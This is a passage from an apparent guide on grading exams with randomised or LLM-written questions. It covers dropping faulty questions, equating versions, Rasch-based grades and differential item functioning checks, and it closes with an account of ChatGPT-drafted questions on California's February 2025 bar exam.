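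Dropping a question can also lower marks. *A Practical Guide to Grade Adjustment or Curving* (Mehvar, 2025) shows this with simulated results for 20 students on a 25-question exam. The weakest student had answered the dropped question correctly, so their mark fell from 36% to 33.3%. In an example from UNT Health Science Center's *Psychometrics*, a student got nine out of ten, including the faulty question. Dropping it lowers the mark from 90% to 88.9%, which could turn an A into a B.

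The pass mark may need to change too. Suppose students need 50% to pass, and one scores 20 out of 40. If the instructor drops a question that this student answered correctly, the result becomes 19 out of 39, or 48.7%, and the student fails. VU Amsterdam's rule of thumb is that no more students should fail after the correction than before it.

If a question is sound but harder than intended, Mehvar suggests giving every student a bonus mark, including those who answered it correctly. This preserves the differences between students' marks.

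### When only a quarter of the class had the faulty question

Now suppose one of the 40 questions has four variants, and ten of the 40 students received a variant that is impossible to solve. The other 30 students averaged 70% on their variants.

Giving the ten affected students a full mark puts them 0.3 marks ahead of the others on average, or 0.75 points out of 100. The advantage is larger for weak students. A student who would have had a 40% chance of answering a sound variant correctly gains 0.6 marks, or 1.5 points.

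Dropping the question for those ten students is more precise, because each effectively receives a fraction of a mark based on their own average. This works best when the question is about as difficult as the rest of the exam. If students usually get 50% on this question and 70% elsewhere, the ten students still gain 0.2 marks, or half a point.

Dropping the question for the whole class is harder to justify, because 30 students answered a sound variant and those who got it right would lose marks they had earned. Giving the whole class the mark treats everyone alike, but then a correct answer to a sound variant is worth no more than a wrong one.

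When one variant of a question is impossible to solve, it is usually best to drop the question for the students who received that variant, or to give them the full mark if the exam software can't drop it. These students may also have lost time on the problem, which is a reason to give the full mark instead. If only the variant's answer key is wrong, the instructor can rescore those students' answers.

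### How testing organisations equate versions

Exam versions can still differ in difficulty after their answer keys are corrected. Testing organisations handle this through equating, a statistical adjustment that makes scores from different versions comparable.

The main problem is separating the difficulty of each exam version from the ability of the students who took it. NCME's *Module 6 Linking and Equating I CTT Methods* (2025) gives the example of a 40-question test whose average score rises from 27 in one year to 30 in another, with different questions each time. The second test may have been easier or the second group stronger, and the averages alone can't show which.

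If an instructor distributes the versions at random within one class, the groups should be equally able on average. A difference between their averages then estimates the difference in difficulty. The usual linear adjustment from version B to version A is

adjusted score = mean of A + (SD of A ÷ SD of B) × (score on B − mean of B),

where SD is the standard deviation. If A has a mean of 74 and a standard deviation of 12, and B has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, a score of 80 on B becomes 86. A simpler method adds the four-point difference between the averages, which gives 84.

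Even the simpler method is risky in small classes. Suppose 20 students take each version and scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of 10 × √(2 ÷ 20), or 3.2 points. In the earlier 20-question exam with matched variants, two versions would typically differ in difficulty by only about 2.4 points. Adding the whole observed difference would therefore usually introduce more error than it removed. Adding about a third of it would be better.

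With 100 students per version, the standard error falls to 1.4 points and equating becomes worthwhile. *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Equating With Randomly Equivalent Groups* (Livingston and Kim, 2010) tested several methods with 50 to 400 people per version, using data from existing tests that at least 9,000 people had taken. Circle-arc equating was the most accurate at every sample size. It fits a curve through the lowest score, the highest score and one point estimated from the data. Even the smallest groups in the study were larger than those in many course exams.

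### Linking versions through common questions

When two groups take different versions of an exam and may differ in ability, testing organisations can include some of the same questions in both versions. For example, one group takes a 40-question exam on Monday and another takes a different 40-question version on Tuesday, with ten questions common to both.

| | Ten common questions | Thirty other questions |
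| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday group | 72% | 70% |
| Tuesday group | 76% | 66% |

The Tuesday group scored four percentage points higher than the Monday group on the common questions. If that advantage carried over to the rest of the exam, the Tuesday group would have scored 74% on Monday's other 30 questions. It scored 66% on Tuesday's other 30, so those were about eight points harder. The instructor would add 8% of 30, or 2.4 marks, to each Tuesday score.

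This calculation goes wrong if Monday's students tell Tuesday's students the common questions. The Tuesday group then looks more able than it is, and its version of the exam looks harder than it is. Equating therefore gives the Tuesday students too many marks, on top of those they gained by knowing the common questions in advance.

Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, reports a long-standing recommendation that the two versions of a test share at least 20 questions, or 20% of the test. The shared questions should represent the rest of the test in content and average difficulty, and appear in similar positions in both versions. The two versions should measure the same thing with equal and high reliability, and students should have no reason to prefer one. Few tests meet these requirements perfectly, and a brief course exam may be far less reliable than they require.

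Conventional equating isn't useful when every student has a different version, because it relies on group results for each version. One student's score isn't enough to tell whether the version was hard or the student was weak. However, many students may still have answered each question, because their versions overlap.

### Grading against the whole question bank

Chen, Hartline and Zoeter use these overlaps to estimate what each student would have scored on the whole bank:

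1. Combine all the answers and fit the Rasch model, which finds the student abilities and question difficulties that make those answers most probable.
2. Use these estimates to predict each student's chance of correctly answering every question the student did not receive.
3. Average the actual results on the questions received and the predicted chances on the rest. This average is the grade.

For the questions a student received, the fitted model predicts as many correct answers as the student gave. The grade therefore equals the student's predicted average over the whole question bank.

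The estimates require a mix of right and wrong answers. If a student gets everything right, for instance, the model can't put an upper limit on that student's ability. The correction method then falls back on a mark of 100%, whichever questions the student drew, so a perfect score on a hard version earns no more than one on an easier version.

In the earlier simulation, 35 students each received ten of 22 questions, and this method reduced the unluckiest student's expected deviation from about 13% to about 1.6%.

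The reduction in total error was much smaller, because the method does not remove the luck involved in answering ten questions.

| Average squared error in the simulation | Ordinary marking | Rasch-based grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the questions drawn | 0.00331 | 0.00004 |
| From luck in answering | 0.0170 | 0.0188 |
| Total | 0.0203 | 0.0188 |

The squared error from the draw fell by 99%, but the squared error from luck in answering rose by about 10%. The typical total error, which is the square root of the total squared error, fell only from 14.2 to 13.7 points out of 100. The method makes the draw fairer but makes a short exam only slightly more precise. Chen and colleagues note that five questions with their method leave about as little error from the draw as 20 with ordinary marking. That is not a good reason to shorten an exam to five questions, because luck in answering would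 then have a much larger effect.

The simulation also generated its answers from the Rasch model, so the model was bound to fit. The researchers ran a more demanding test with the real answers. They treated some of each student's answers as a short exam and used them to predict the student's average on all 22 questions. With more than ten questions per student, their method's average squared error was 16% to 20% smaller than with ordinary marking, which means a typical error 8% to 11% smaller. With five or fewer questions, ordinary marking did at least as well.

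### How two scores of six out of ten become different grades

Suppose half the questions in a bank are easy (Rasch difficulty −1) and half are hard (+1). Ana and Ben each get six out of ten, but Ana received seven easy questions and three hard ones, while Ben received three easy and seven hard.

The model looks for the ability θ at which Ana's expected score is six:

7 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ + 1)) + 3 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − 1)) = 6

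The solution is θ = 0.04. At that ability, Ana has a 73.9% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 27.7% chance of answering a hard one correctly. Half the bank is easy and half is hard, so her grade is the average of the two, about 51%.

For Ben, the numbers of easy and hard questions change places:

3 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ + 1)) + 7 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − 1)) = 6

This gives θ = 0.93, so Ben has an 87.3% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 48.3% chance of answering a hard one correctly. His grade is about 68%. A student who answered six questions correctly out of five easy and five hard ones would keep a grade of 60%.

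In the Rasch model, once the difficulties of the questions are known, the estimate of a student's ability depends only on which questions the student received and how many they answered correctly. Ana would still get 51% if her six correct answers were for the three hard questions and three of the seven easy ones.

The result depends heavily on the difficulty estimates. If the true difficulties were −0.5 and +0.5, the correct grades would be about 55% and 64%. The gap between Ana and Ben would be 9 points instead of 17, so an instructor who overestimated the differences in difficulty would penalise Ana too much.

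### Objections to adjusted grades

Many students will find the calculation hard to check. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that practical use requires a simple and clear explanation. An instructor can publish the estimated difficulties and a small spreadsheet in which students enter their score and see their grade. This lets Ana check how 60% became 51%. She still can't check whether the difficulties are right, because they depend on her classmates' answers, and this is a serious drawback if a student challenges the grade.

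The model may also fit badly. It assumes that students differ in a single ability and that all questions separate strong students from weak ones equally well. It also ignores guessing, so a weak student who draws many hard questions may get too high a grade. Instructors can check the fit by hiding some answers from the model and seeing whether it predicts them better than students' raw averages do. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (Zeileis, 2024) demonstrates another check by testing whether some questions on a first-year mathematics exam were easier or harder for certain groups of students.

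Estimates of the sample size needed differ. *The test of basic Mechanics Conceptual Understanding (bMCU)* cites earlier work in which about 35 people were considered enough to fit a Rasch model. *Evaluating the psychometric properties of the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale* cites a figure of 243 for 99% confidence that no difficulty estimate is off by more than 0.5 units. An error of that size would matter in the example of Ana and Ben.

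For exams with many variants, the number of answers to each variant matters more than the size of the class. Suppose students answer 71% of questions correctly and the real difficulties of a question's variants have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Adjusting fully for the estimated difficulties reduces error only if each variant has more than about

0.71 × 0.29 ÷ 0.075² = 37 answers.

With 12 answers per variant, as in the physics midterms, full adjustment would do more harm than good. In a mixed bank where difficulties have a standard deviation of 20 points, only about five answers are needed by the same calculation. The method therefore suits random draws from a mixed bank much better than closely matched variants. A statistician could improve it for matched variants by pulling each estimate towards the average for its question.

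Six out of ten on a hard version of the exam shows more knowledge than six out of ten on an easy one, but ordinary marking gives both the same grade. Students may object most strongly to getting different grades for the same number of correct answers. The instructor should announce the method before the exam, because Ana could reasonably feel cheated if she learned of it only after losing nine points.

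One compromise is to raise grades but never lower them. Ana would keep her 60% and Ben would get 68%, which reduces the unfairness by about half without taking marks from anyone. This approach also raises the class average, so it suits courses with fixed grade boundaries better than courses that rank students against each other.

### When a simpler remedy is better

When variants are closely matched, it is often best not to adjust the marks. If one variant is ten percentage points harder than the others, a student who gets it loses an average of 0.1 marks, or 0.25 points out of 100 on a 40-question exam. Fowler and colleagues judged the differences between versions in their two computing courses small enough to keep using random question pools.

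When an exam has only a few versions, each taken by at least 50 randomly assigned students, adjusting the averages is easier to explain than the Rasch-based method. It is most useful when the versions differ greatly in difficulty. An instructor who finds that one version was 12 points harder than another can add most of that difference to the marks on the harder version and show students the two averages.

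Another option is a second-chance exam, which Fowler and colleagues suggest to help students who got a hard version. Students can take it to improve or replace their mark, and nobody has to estimate difficulty. But the instructor has to write and supervise another exam, which could have faults of its own.

If students take a second exam and keep the better mark, and each mark has a standard error of 4.5 points, a student whose knowledge hasn't changed gains an average of 2.5 points by luck alone. That is more than the typical effect of the version in the 20-question exam with matched variants, so the instructor should offer the second exam to everyone. Letting the second mark replace the first avoids this inflation, but some students will end up with a lower mark than their first.

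## Fairness between groups of students

Adjusting marks for difficulty assumes that a hard question is equally hard for all students of the same ability. Some questions are harder for one group, such as students working in a second language, even when the answer key is correct and the course covered the material. The class's average score doesn't reveal this difference, so the instructor has to look for it in the question's wording before the exam and, in large courses, in students' answers afterwards.

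### How a correct question can disadvantage a group

A question's setting might be unfamiliar to some students. For example, a student who has never played cards may know how to calculate the probability of drawing a heart from a shuffled deck but not know how many hearts there are. Adding "The deck has 52 cards, 13 of them hearts" to the question fixes this.

Suppose an LLM adds an unnecessary 80-word story to each of 20 exam questions. A student who reads 240 words a minute needs about 7 extra minutes, and one who reads 120 words a minute needs about 13. In a one-hour exam, the slower reader therefore has less time to answer than the faster one, by about a tenth of the exam, for reasons unrelated to the subject unless the exam tests reading.

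**Stereotyped or upsetting content.** If every engineer in an exam is a man, or every example of poverty comes from one country, some students may find it distracting or insulting. *Identifying Fairness Issues in Automatically Generated Testing Content* (Stowe, Longwill and colleagues, 2024) looked for such problems in material generated for a large English proficiency test, as well as for content relevant to only some test takers.

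Some question formats are inaccessible to students with disabilities. Screen readers, which read text aloud to blind students, can't read an equation saved as a picture. Students who can't use a mouse may be unable to answer a drag-and-drop question. A graph needs a written description that includes everything required to solve the problem without giving away the answer. Preparing these descriptions is a lot of work when a question has many variants. For example, one of the physics banks by Liu and colleagues has 48 variants of a problem about a block on a slope and uses figures, so an instructor might need to check dozens of descriptions.

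### Different stories for different students

When everyone gets the same question, an unfamiliar setting affects a whole group of students, and the instructor has a fair chance of noticing. Contextual variation, which changes the story but not the solution, makes the effect harder to notice. Only a few students get each story, and only some of them lack the knowledge it requires. For example, the earlier problem about a boat and an elastic net required students to realise that the water was still slowing the boat.

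Suppose 3 of the 20 stories in a bank depend on something that international students are less likely to know, and each lowers their chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points. Their average chance of correctly answering a question drawn from that bank then falls by 3 percentage points (3 ÷ 20 × 20). If every bank in the exam has the same flaw, international students score an average of 3 points lower out of 100.

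The exam could still count as fair before the draw, because the flawed stories lower a student's expected score and their average on the whole bank by the same amount. Removing the luck of the draw therefore doesn't make a biased bank fair.

The instructor is also unlikely to identify the three stories from the results, because in a class of 240 with 48 international students, each variant gets about 12 answers, only two or three of them from international students.

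### Comparing students of equal ability

A difference in two groups' results doesn't by itself show that a question is unfair, because one group may have learned more. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, call this overall difference "impact" and distinguish it from differential item functioning (DIF), which is a difference between students of equal ability. The analysis has four steps:

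1. Choose the group that might be at a disadvantage (the focal group) and the group to compare it with (the reference group).
2. Match students on ability, usually by sorting them into bands by exam score.
3. Within each band, compare how often the two groups answered the question correctly.
4. Combine the comparisons from all the bands.

Exam scores are an imperfect way to match students, since a biased exam gives biased scores. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) explains that ETS therefore runs the analysis twice. The first run identifies suspicious questions, and the second matches students on their scores without those questions.

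Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis helps if only a few questions are biased. If an LLM has written every question in the same wordy style, slow readers score lower throughout the exam, and the analysis, which matches students by total score, compares them with faster readers who know less. No single question then stands out. Because DIF analysis can only show that a question disadvantages a group more than the rest of the exam does, instructors should check the reading load directly.

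### A worked example with 400 students

The Mantel-Haenszel method is a common way to combine the bands. *Differential Item Functioning Among English Language Learners on a Large-Scale Mathematics Assessment* describes how it works. In the invented data below, 200 native speakers and 200 second-language students answer a question with a long story.

| Exam score | Native speakers: right | Native speakers: wrong | Second-language: right | Second-language: wrong |
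| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 16 | 24 | 24 | 56 |
| Middle | 52 | 28 | 40 | 40 |
| High | 68 | 12 | 30 | 10 |
| **Total** | 136 | 64 | 94 | 106 |

Overall, 68% of native speakers and 47% of second-language students answered correctly, a gap of 21 points. But more of the second-language students are in the low band, so part of the gap may reflect a difference in knowledge. Within the three bands, the gaps are 10, 15 and 10 points.

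For each band, multiply the native speakers' right answers by the second-language students' wrong answers, and divide by the number of students in the band. Add up the results. Then do the same with the native speakers' wrong answers and the second-language students' right answers:

(16 × 56) ÷ 120 + (52 × 40) ÷ 160 + (68 × 10) ÷ 120 = 26.1

(24 × 24) ÷ 120 + (28 × 40) ÷ 160 + (12 × 30) ÷ 120 = 14.8

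The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is 26.1 ÷ 14.8, or about 1.77. This means a native speaker's odds of answering correctly (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) are about 1.77 times those of a second-language student with a similar score. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The 95% interval is about 1.1 to 2.7.

ETS converts the ratio to a scale on which negative values mean that the question is harder for the focal group:

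−2.35 × ln(1.77) = −1.34.

Zieky explains that ETS puts a question in category A if the value is smaller than 1.0 in size or not significantly different from zero, and in category C if the value is at least 1.5 in size and significantly greater than 1.0. All other questions, including this one, are in category B, for small to moderate differences.

If native speakers had been spread across the exam-score bands in the same way as the second-language students, 59% of them would have answered correctly. So 12 percentage points of the 21-point gap remain after matching, and the other 9 come from differences in exam scores.

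### Gaps that change with ability

In this example, the odds ratio is similar in all three bands (1.6, 1.9 and 1.9). A roughly constant gap like this is called uniform DIF. If the gap changes with ability, it is called non-uniform DIF. For example, if a difficult question requires some knowledge of baseball, nearly all the weaker students may get it wrong, whether or not they know the game. Knowing baseball would then make a difference only among stronger students.

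The Mantel-Haenszel method can miss such a pattern, especially if one group does better in the low band and the other in the high band, because the differences cancel out. Logistic regression can detect both kinds:

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁θ + b₂G + b₃θG

P is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the student's ability, and G is 1 for the focal group and 0 for the reference group. If b₃ is zero, the gap between the groups is b₂ at every ability level; otherwise, the gap changes with ability.

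### Why DIF does not prove bias

A question can show DIF and still be fair. Zieky gives the example of a question about breast cancer that women find easier than men with the same scores do. It is fair in a licensing exam for nurses, who all need to know the answer, but might be unfair in a test of general knowledge. DIF can also appear when an exam contains only one or two questions on a topic. If a mathematics exam is mostly algebra, students with equal scores are well matched on algebra but perhaps not on geometry, so a good geometry question may show DIF.

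Finding the cause of differential item functioning (DIF) is often difficult. *Grade-Related Differential Item Functioning in General English Proficiency Test-Kids Listening* (Liao and Yao, 2021) compared fifth- and sixth-graders on a listening test and found DIF in 16 questions. Two experienced teachers could suggest reasons for only four.

If ETS finds a category C question after an exam but before releasing scores, people who did not work on the test, including some from outside ETS, review the question. ETS removes it from the scoring if they judge it may be unfair. An instructor could ask a colleague to review questions in the same way. Deleting every question with DIF would be a mistake, because it could remove whole topics that the course taught.

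### What an instructor with 50 students can do

DIF analysis needs far more students than most courses have. *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* recommends at least 200 people per group for logistic regression. If a fifth of a class is working in a second language, the class would need 1,000 students to reach that minimum.

Even with 200 students in each group, the analysis would have only about a 70% chance of detecting the difference in the example. With 25 in each group, the chance would be about 15%, and the interval for the odds ratio would run from about 0.5 to 6, so the question could be anywhere from somewhat easier to much harder for second-language students.

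Testing for DIF can also produce false alarms. If an instructor tests 40 fair questions at the 5% level, about two will show DIF by chance. ACT's *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* similarly notes that when only about 5% of the questions on a large test show DIF, many of them may be false positives.

An instructor with 50 students, 10 of them second-language students, can learn more by combining questions than by testing each one separately. If an exam has 20 questions with stories and 20 without, on similar topics and of similar difficulty, the instructor can subtract each student's percentage correct on the plain questions from their percentage correct on the story questions. The instructor can then compare the average difference for the 10 second-language students with that for the other 40. This comparison has an 80% chance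 of detecting a gap of about 14 percentage points, while a single question would need a gap of about 45 for the same chance. The comparison can show whether stories are a problem in general, but not which stories cause it.

When students get random variants of a question, the instructor can make an even better comparison by writing half of each bank's variants with a story and half without. Chance then decides which students get the stories. If the stories lower second-language students' marks more than their classmates', differences in topic can't be the reason.

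Most of the work of making an exam fair still has to happen before students take it. For each question, the instructor can list what a student must know that the course did not teach, then explain it or remove it. If a former student tries out the questions, as suggested earlier, one who speaks English as a second language could also point out confusing phrases. Someone should also complete the exam with a keyboard and a screen reader.

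An LLM can help with the list, but a question it doesn't flag may still be unfair. The Center for Assessment (2026), an American non-profit, concludes that AI can identify potential sources of bias but can't replace data from students. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 school test questions. The predictions explained between 4% and 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on the groups compared. Many of the words associated with DIF reflected subtopics that the tests were supposed to cover. Maeda and Lu suggest using the method where groups are too small for a normal DIF analysis, but it is only accurate enough for choosing which questions to reread.

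### Evidence on AI-written questions

The best evidence comes from the comparison with TIMSS questions described earlier. In *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues (2025) gave 1,201 Polish fourth-graders a mix of LLM-written and real TIMSS questions and tested for DIF between boys and girls. Only four questions showed DIF, all of it moderate. Two were LLM-written and two were from TIMSS. Three questions about electrical conductivity were harder for girls, and one about staying healthy was harder for boys.

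This is encouraging, but the study could easily have missed smaller differences. Each pupil answered a quarter of the questions, so each question had about 150 answers each from boys and girls. The researchers also used a strict correction for testing so many questions, which reduces false positives but makes real differences harder to detect.

The LLM also tended to repeat questions, including questions about electrical conductivity. If a topic slightly favours one group, an exam with five questions on it gives that group five small advantages, even if none is large enough to be detected as differential item functioning (DIF). Instructors can prevent this by deciding how many questions each topic gets.

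The study left out non-native speakers and pupils whose disabilities prevented them from taking part, so it provides no evidence about the groups most at risk from long stories and inaccessible formats.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* reports a university study involving 45 students in Warsaw and Vienna and 22 questions that GPT-4o wrote for a course on natural language processing, 17 of which were usable. The researchers found differential item functioning (DIF) in two questions, but they compared students above and below the median ability, so the result doesn't show whether the questions were fair to groups such as women or second-language students.

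One of the two estimates is also implausible, because it implies that the stronger group's odds of a correct answer were about 10³³ times those of equally able students in the weaker group. Regression estimates this extreme usually mean that there is too little data for a meaningful result.

The results from item response theory (IRT) are inconsistent too. The abstract reports strong discrimination, and the text gives an average of 0.75, but the table of results shows negative values for 10 of the 17 questions and an average of about −0.13. If the table is right, stronger students were less likely than weaker students to answer correctly on most of the questions, and the ability estimates used to check for DIF are unreliable.

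The Learning Agency's *The Universal Math Exam Pilot*, which tested LLM-written mathematics questions, lists cultural bias among the remaining problems. None of this evidence shows that AI-written questions are generally less fair than human-written ones, but it also doesn't show that they are equally fair to second-language and disabled students.

### Tailoring stories to students' interests or culture

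An LLM can write a new story for a question in seconds, so an instructor could give each student one that suits their interests or background. A football fan might get a statistics question about goals, and a musician one about concert tickets. Supporters of culturally responsive assessment argue that supposedly neutral questions often reflect the culture of their writers, and that students learn more easily when material connects with their lives. Tailored stories might therefore make an exam more engaging and reduce the disadvantage to students who would otherwise face unfamiliar settings.

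LLMs are not yet very good at writing culturally responsive questions, at least with simple prompts. Lambert and Jones, in *STEM item generation*, asked the free version of ChatGPT-4o for 100 multiple-choice questions for an introductory biology exam, then for another 100 that were culturally responsive. The answer keys were nearly all correct, but the cultural element was often just a nationality added to the first sentence. One question began with a Palestinian engineer designing green roofs, then asked which plant structure reduces water loss. Others risked reinforcing stereotypes, such as one about cousin marriages in a Pakistani village. The set included no people with disabilities, and its format did not ensure that disabled students could use it.

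The request also changed what the exam tested. Ecology, farming, plant biology and food made up 26% of the ordinary questions and 70% of the culturally responsive ones. Topics such as genetics and enzymes received little attention, so a student who had learned those well would have had less chance to show it.

Lambert and Jones repeated the requests from two other accounts, and the results depended on the account's history. With a new account, asking for cultural responsiveness reduced the share of questions about cells from 55% to 4% and raised the share about ecology from 4% to 44%. With an account that had discussed far-right news, more than half the culturally responsive questions were about animal structure and function. Three instructors who used the same prompt could get quite different exams. Instructors should turn off the chatbot's memory and specify the topics, whether or not they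 want culturally tailored stories in the questions.

Tailoring questions also requires knowing how hard different students will find them. Brant and colleagues asked four LLMs to rate the difficulty of questions from Brazil's ENEM exam. To test whether the models could adjust for different students, they added phrases such as "students in Finland" to the prompt, covering seven countries. The ratings changed by only about 0.35 points on a ten-point scale, and the changes differed between models.

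Only Llama's changes followed the countries' ranks on PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. If rank 1 is the best, as in PISA's own tables, these changes went in the wrong direction, because Llama rated questions as easier for students in countries with weaker PISA results. The correct adjustments are unknown because students outside Brazil don't normally take ENEM, but the models disagreed, so they can't all be right. Brant and colleagues advise against mentioning students' nationality or other demographic details in such prompts.

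Tailoring questions to students' interests makes scores harder to compare, even when the stories are excellent. If football fans average 76% on the football version and musicians average 70% on the music version, the instructor can't tell whether the football version was easier or the football fans knew the material better, because versions are assigned by interest rather than at random. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis can't help because it needs students from both groups to answer the same question.

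Adding common questions would help only if they are fair to both groups. Familiarity with a question's setting can also be a disadvantage. A student who sails may know that drag changes with speed and hesitate over a problem that treats it as constant.

In a graded exam, it is safer to use settings that all students have seen in the course and to explain any others in the question. Tailored stories are better suited to practice, where nobody needs to compare scores. When practicing, students can choose their own settings, so the LLM doesn't have to guess from their nationality. They can also ask for another question if the story makes no sense to them.

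## Disclosure, responsibility and rules

When a student challenges an exam question, a university cannot adequately respond by saying that an LLM wrote it, because people chose to use the LLM, approved the question and decided which version the student received. Before the exam, the university should settle who makes each of these decisions, what they have to record and what they tell students.

### Who answers for the exam

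An instructor who approves a question is responsible for it, whether they wrote it, took it from a textbook or had an LLM draft it. They can't answer for everything else, such as what a software company does with uploaded files.

| | Answers for | Should be able to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructor | Each question and its key | A worked solution and where the course taught the material |
| Department | Checks on the whole exam | Who reviewed it, how far the versions differed and how it handled faulty questions |
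| University | Rules, contracts and appeals | Which AI tools staff may use, with what data, and how students can appeal |
| Software supplier | How the product works | Which version each student received and what happens to uploaded files |

Universities often don't do their part. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) reports that individual staff and departments have driven most of the innovation with AI, while many institutions have big gaps in their approach to questions such as assessment. Fleming works for the Office for Students, which regulates higher education in England, and Harrison-Graves for Advance HE, which supports university teaching. An instructor at a university with such gaps can at least ask the head of department to confirm in writing that LLM drafting is allowed and who gives final approval.

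### Records that make a challenge answerable

| Record | Challenge it helps to answer |
| --- | --- |
| The exact questions each student saw, with the order of the options | "My exam was harder than my friend's." |
| The page or lecture each question is based on | "We never covered this." |
| The reviewer's name and own solution | "Another answer is also right." |
| The LLM's draft and every later edit | "How did this mistake get in?" |
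| The model, prompt, source files and date | "Do other questions have the same fault?" |
| Any change to the key or marks | "Why did my classmate's mark go up?" |

Saving the prompt alone is not enough, because the same prompt can produce a different question the next day and the provider may withdraw the model before an appeal is over. Exam software that stores only a link to each question can cause a similar problem, since a later edit to the question bank changes what the appeal panel sees. It is safer to export the full text of every version as soon as the exam ends. For 240 students and 40 questions, the export would have 9,600 rows, which fit in an ordinary spreadsheet.

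In the earlier question about a confidence interval, option B was also correct, and the reviewer replaced it. A student might appeal, saying that B was true. If the export shows that this student saw the new wording, the instructor only has to explain why the new B is false. If it shows the old wording, someone failed to update the bank, and the instructor can find everyone else who received the same text and accept B for all of them.

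A student who appeals needs to see the question, the answer key and the reason for the decision. Only the appeal panel needs the full record, because giving students every variant would make the question bank useless the following year.

### The California bar exam of February 2025

The best-documented dispute about AI-written questions concerns the California bar exam, which decides who may practise law in the state. In February 2025, 4,231 people sat the exam. The State Bar of California, which runs it, had just stopped using the national multiple-choice test, the Multistate Bar Examination, and hired the test-preparation company Kaplan to write new questions. The State Bar explained what happened next in a petition to the state's Supreme Court, *Request that the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*.

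In late October 2024, the State Bar's admissions staff found they had too few questions on some subtopics. They asked ACS Ventures, the consulting company that analysed the exam's results, to draft more. ACS wrote prompts for those subtopics and ran them through ChatGPT. It edited the drafts into a standard structure but didn't check whether they were legally accurate, free of bias or suitable for new lawyers.

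Panels of lawyers and law teachers did check those things, without knowing who had written each question, and at least one subject expert reviewed every question for legal accuracy. However, ACS, the company that helped write the ChatGPT questions, also trained the panels and later analysed how the questions had performed.

The exam had 200 multiple-choice questions, of which 171 counted. ChatGPT had drafted 29 of the 200, and the rest came from Kaplan and the State Bar's question bank for its first-year law students' exam. The number of questions that didn't count was also 29, by coincidence.

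| | ChatGPT (ACS) | Kaplan | First-year exam bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions on the exam | 29 | 117 | 54 |
| Questions that counted | 23 | 100 | 48 |
| Dropped for negative discrimination | 6 (21%) | 9 (8%) | 2 (4%) |
| Dropped for other reasons | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Average proportion correct, questions that counted | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Average discrimination, questions that counted | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
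| Average discrimination, all questions | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The petition gives averages only for the questions that counted, after the State Bar had removed the worst ones. In those averages, ChatGPT's questions look nearly as good as the others. The last row, calculated from the petition's figures, includes the removed questions, and there ChatGPT's do noticeably worse. If the source of a question made no difference, six or more of the 17 questions with negative discrimination would have come from ChatGPT only about 2% of the time.

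The mix of subjects doesn't seem to explain the gap. ChatGPT drafted about half of the criminal law questions, including all four with negative discrimination. Some of ChatGPT's questions had also been tested before the exam. ACS had drafted 14 questions for a trial in November 2024, and 11 of the 29 ChatGPT questions had performed well in that trial.

The State Bar's expert had doubts about six questions on the exam, but ChatGPT had drafted none of them, so legal accuracy wasn't the obvious problem with its questions. Similarly, in the studies of instructor review, experts approved questions that then failed to separate stronger students from weaker ones.

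### How the public found out

Most complaints after the exam were about technology. In a State Bar survey, 86% of respondents reported at least one technical problem during the multiple-choice section. According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, many test takers also said at public meetings that typos and strange wording had made them suspect AI.

Some people had correctly suspected that the State Bar of California had used AI for exam questions. The State Bar disclosed this in a news release in April 2025, Fortune reported. The justices of the California Supreme Court had not known about it. Bloomberg Law's *California Supreme Court Wants Bar to Explain AI Exam Questions* (2025) reports that on 24 April they told the State Bar to explain how and why it had used AI.

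Mary Basick, an assistant dean at the University of California, Irvine School of Law, was the most quoted critic. "Having the questions drafted by non-lawyers using artificial intelligence is just unbelievable," she said in a report carried by Newsday. According to GovTech, she also objected that the court and the Committee of Bar Examiners had approved an exam with questions by Kaplan. Katie Moran, who teaches at the University of San Francisco School of Law, asked who had told a company with no background in bar exam questions to write some, and what guidelines it had received.

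The State Bar replied in its petition that every question had gone through the same reviews, and that the 171 scored questions had a reliability of 0.89, above its target of 0.80. That figure is a reasonable defence of the exam as a whole but a weak defence of ChatGPT's questions, because 148 of the 171 came from other sources.

The State Bar conceded that its admissions staff had not clearly told its leaders that ACS was writing questions, and it had since reorganised the department. Its executive director, Leah Wilson, acknowledged that nobody had copy-edited the questions and that she had learned of some typos from Reddit, according to Axios' *California bar exam's AI scandal sets stage for high-stakes retake* (2025).

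### What the remedies were for

The State Bar dropped every question with negative discrimination, whoever had written it. It also asked the court to let it fill in missing answers with the Rasch model's predictions and set the multiple-choice part of the pass mark at 114 correct answers out of 171, instead of the 120 its testing expert had recommended. Both adjustments were meant to make up for the technical failures, not for the use of AI.

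The court approved the scoring on 2 May 2025. It accepted that the exam had enough reliable questions but remained concerned about "the previously undisclosed use of artificial intelligence", according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Justices Accept Bar Exam Scoring Despite AI News* (2025). It ordered the State Bar to return to the Multistate Bar Examination for July. Axios reports that the court also ordered a return to in-person exams, and that a state senate committee approved an independent review by the state auditor. On 21 February, two months before the disclosure, the State Bar had already offered a free July exam to people who withdrew or failed, according to the Daily Journal.

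### Which lessons carry over to a course

The people who approve an exam need to know how its questions were produced. In California, neither the court nor the State Bar's leaders knew this, so they could not ask for extra checks. In a university, the colleague or exam board that signs off the paper needs the same information, which can be given in one sentence.

Someone other than the question writer should also look at the results. A course instructor usually writes the questions and reviews the results, as ACS did, and may be reluctant to see faults in questions they prompted and approved. A colleague who sees only the statistics and the text of the five worst questions could usefully check them in half an hour.

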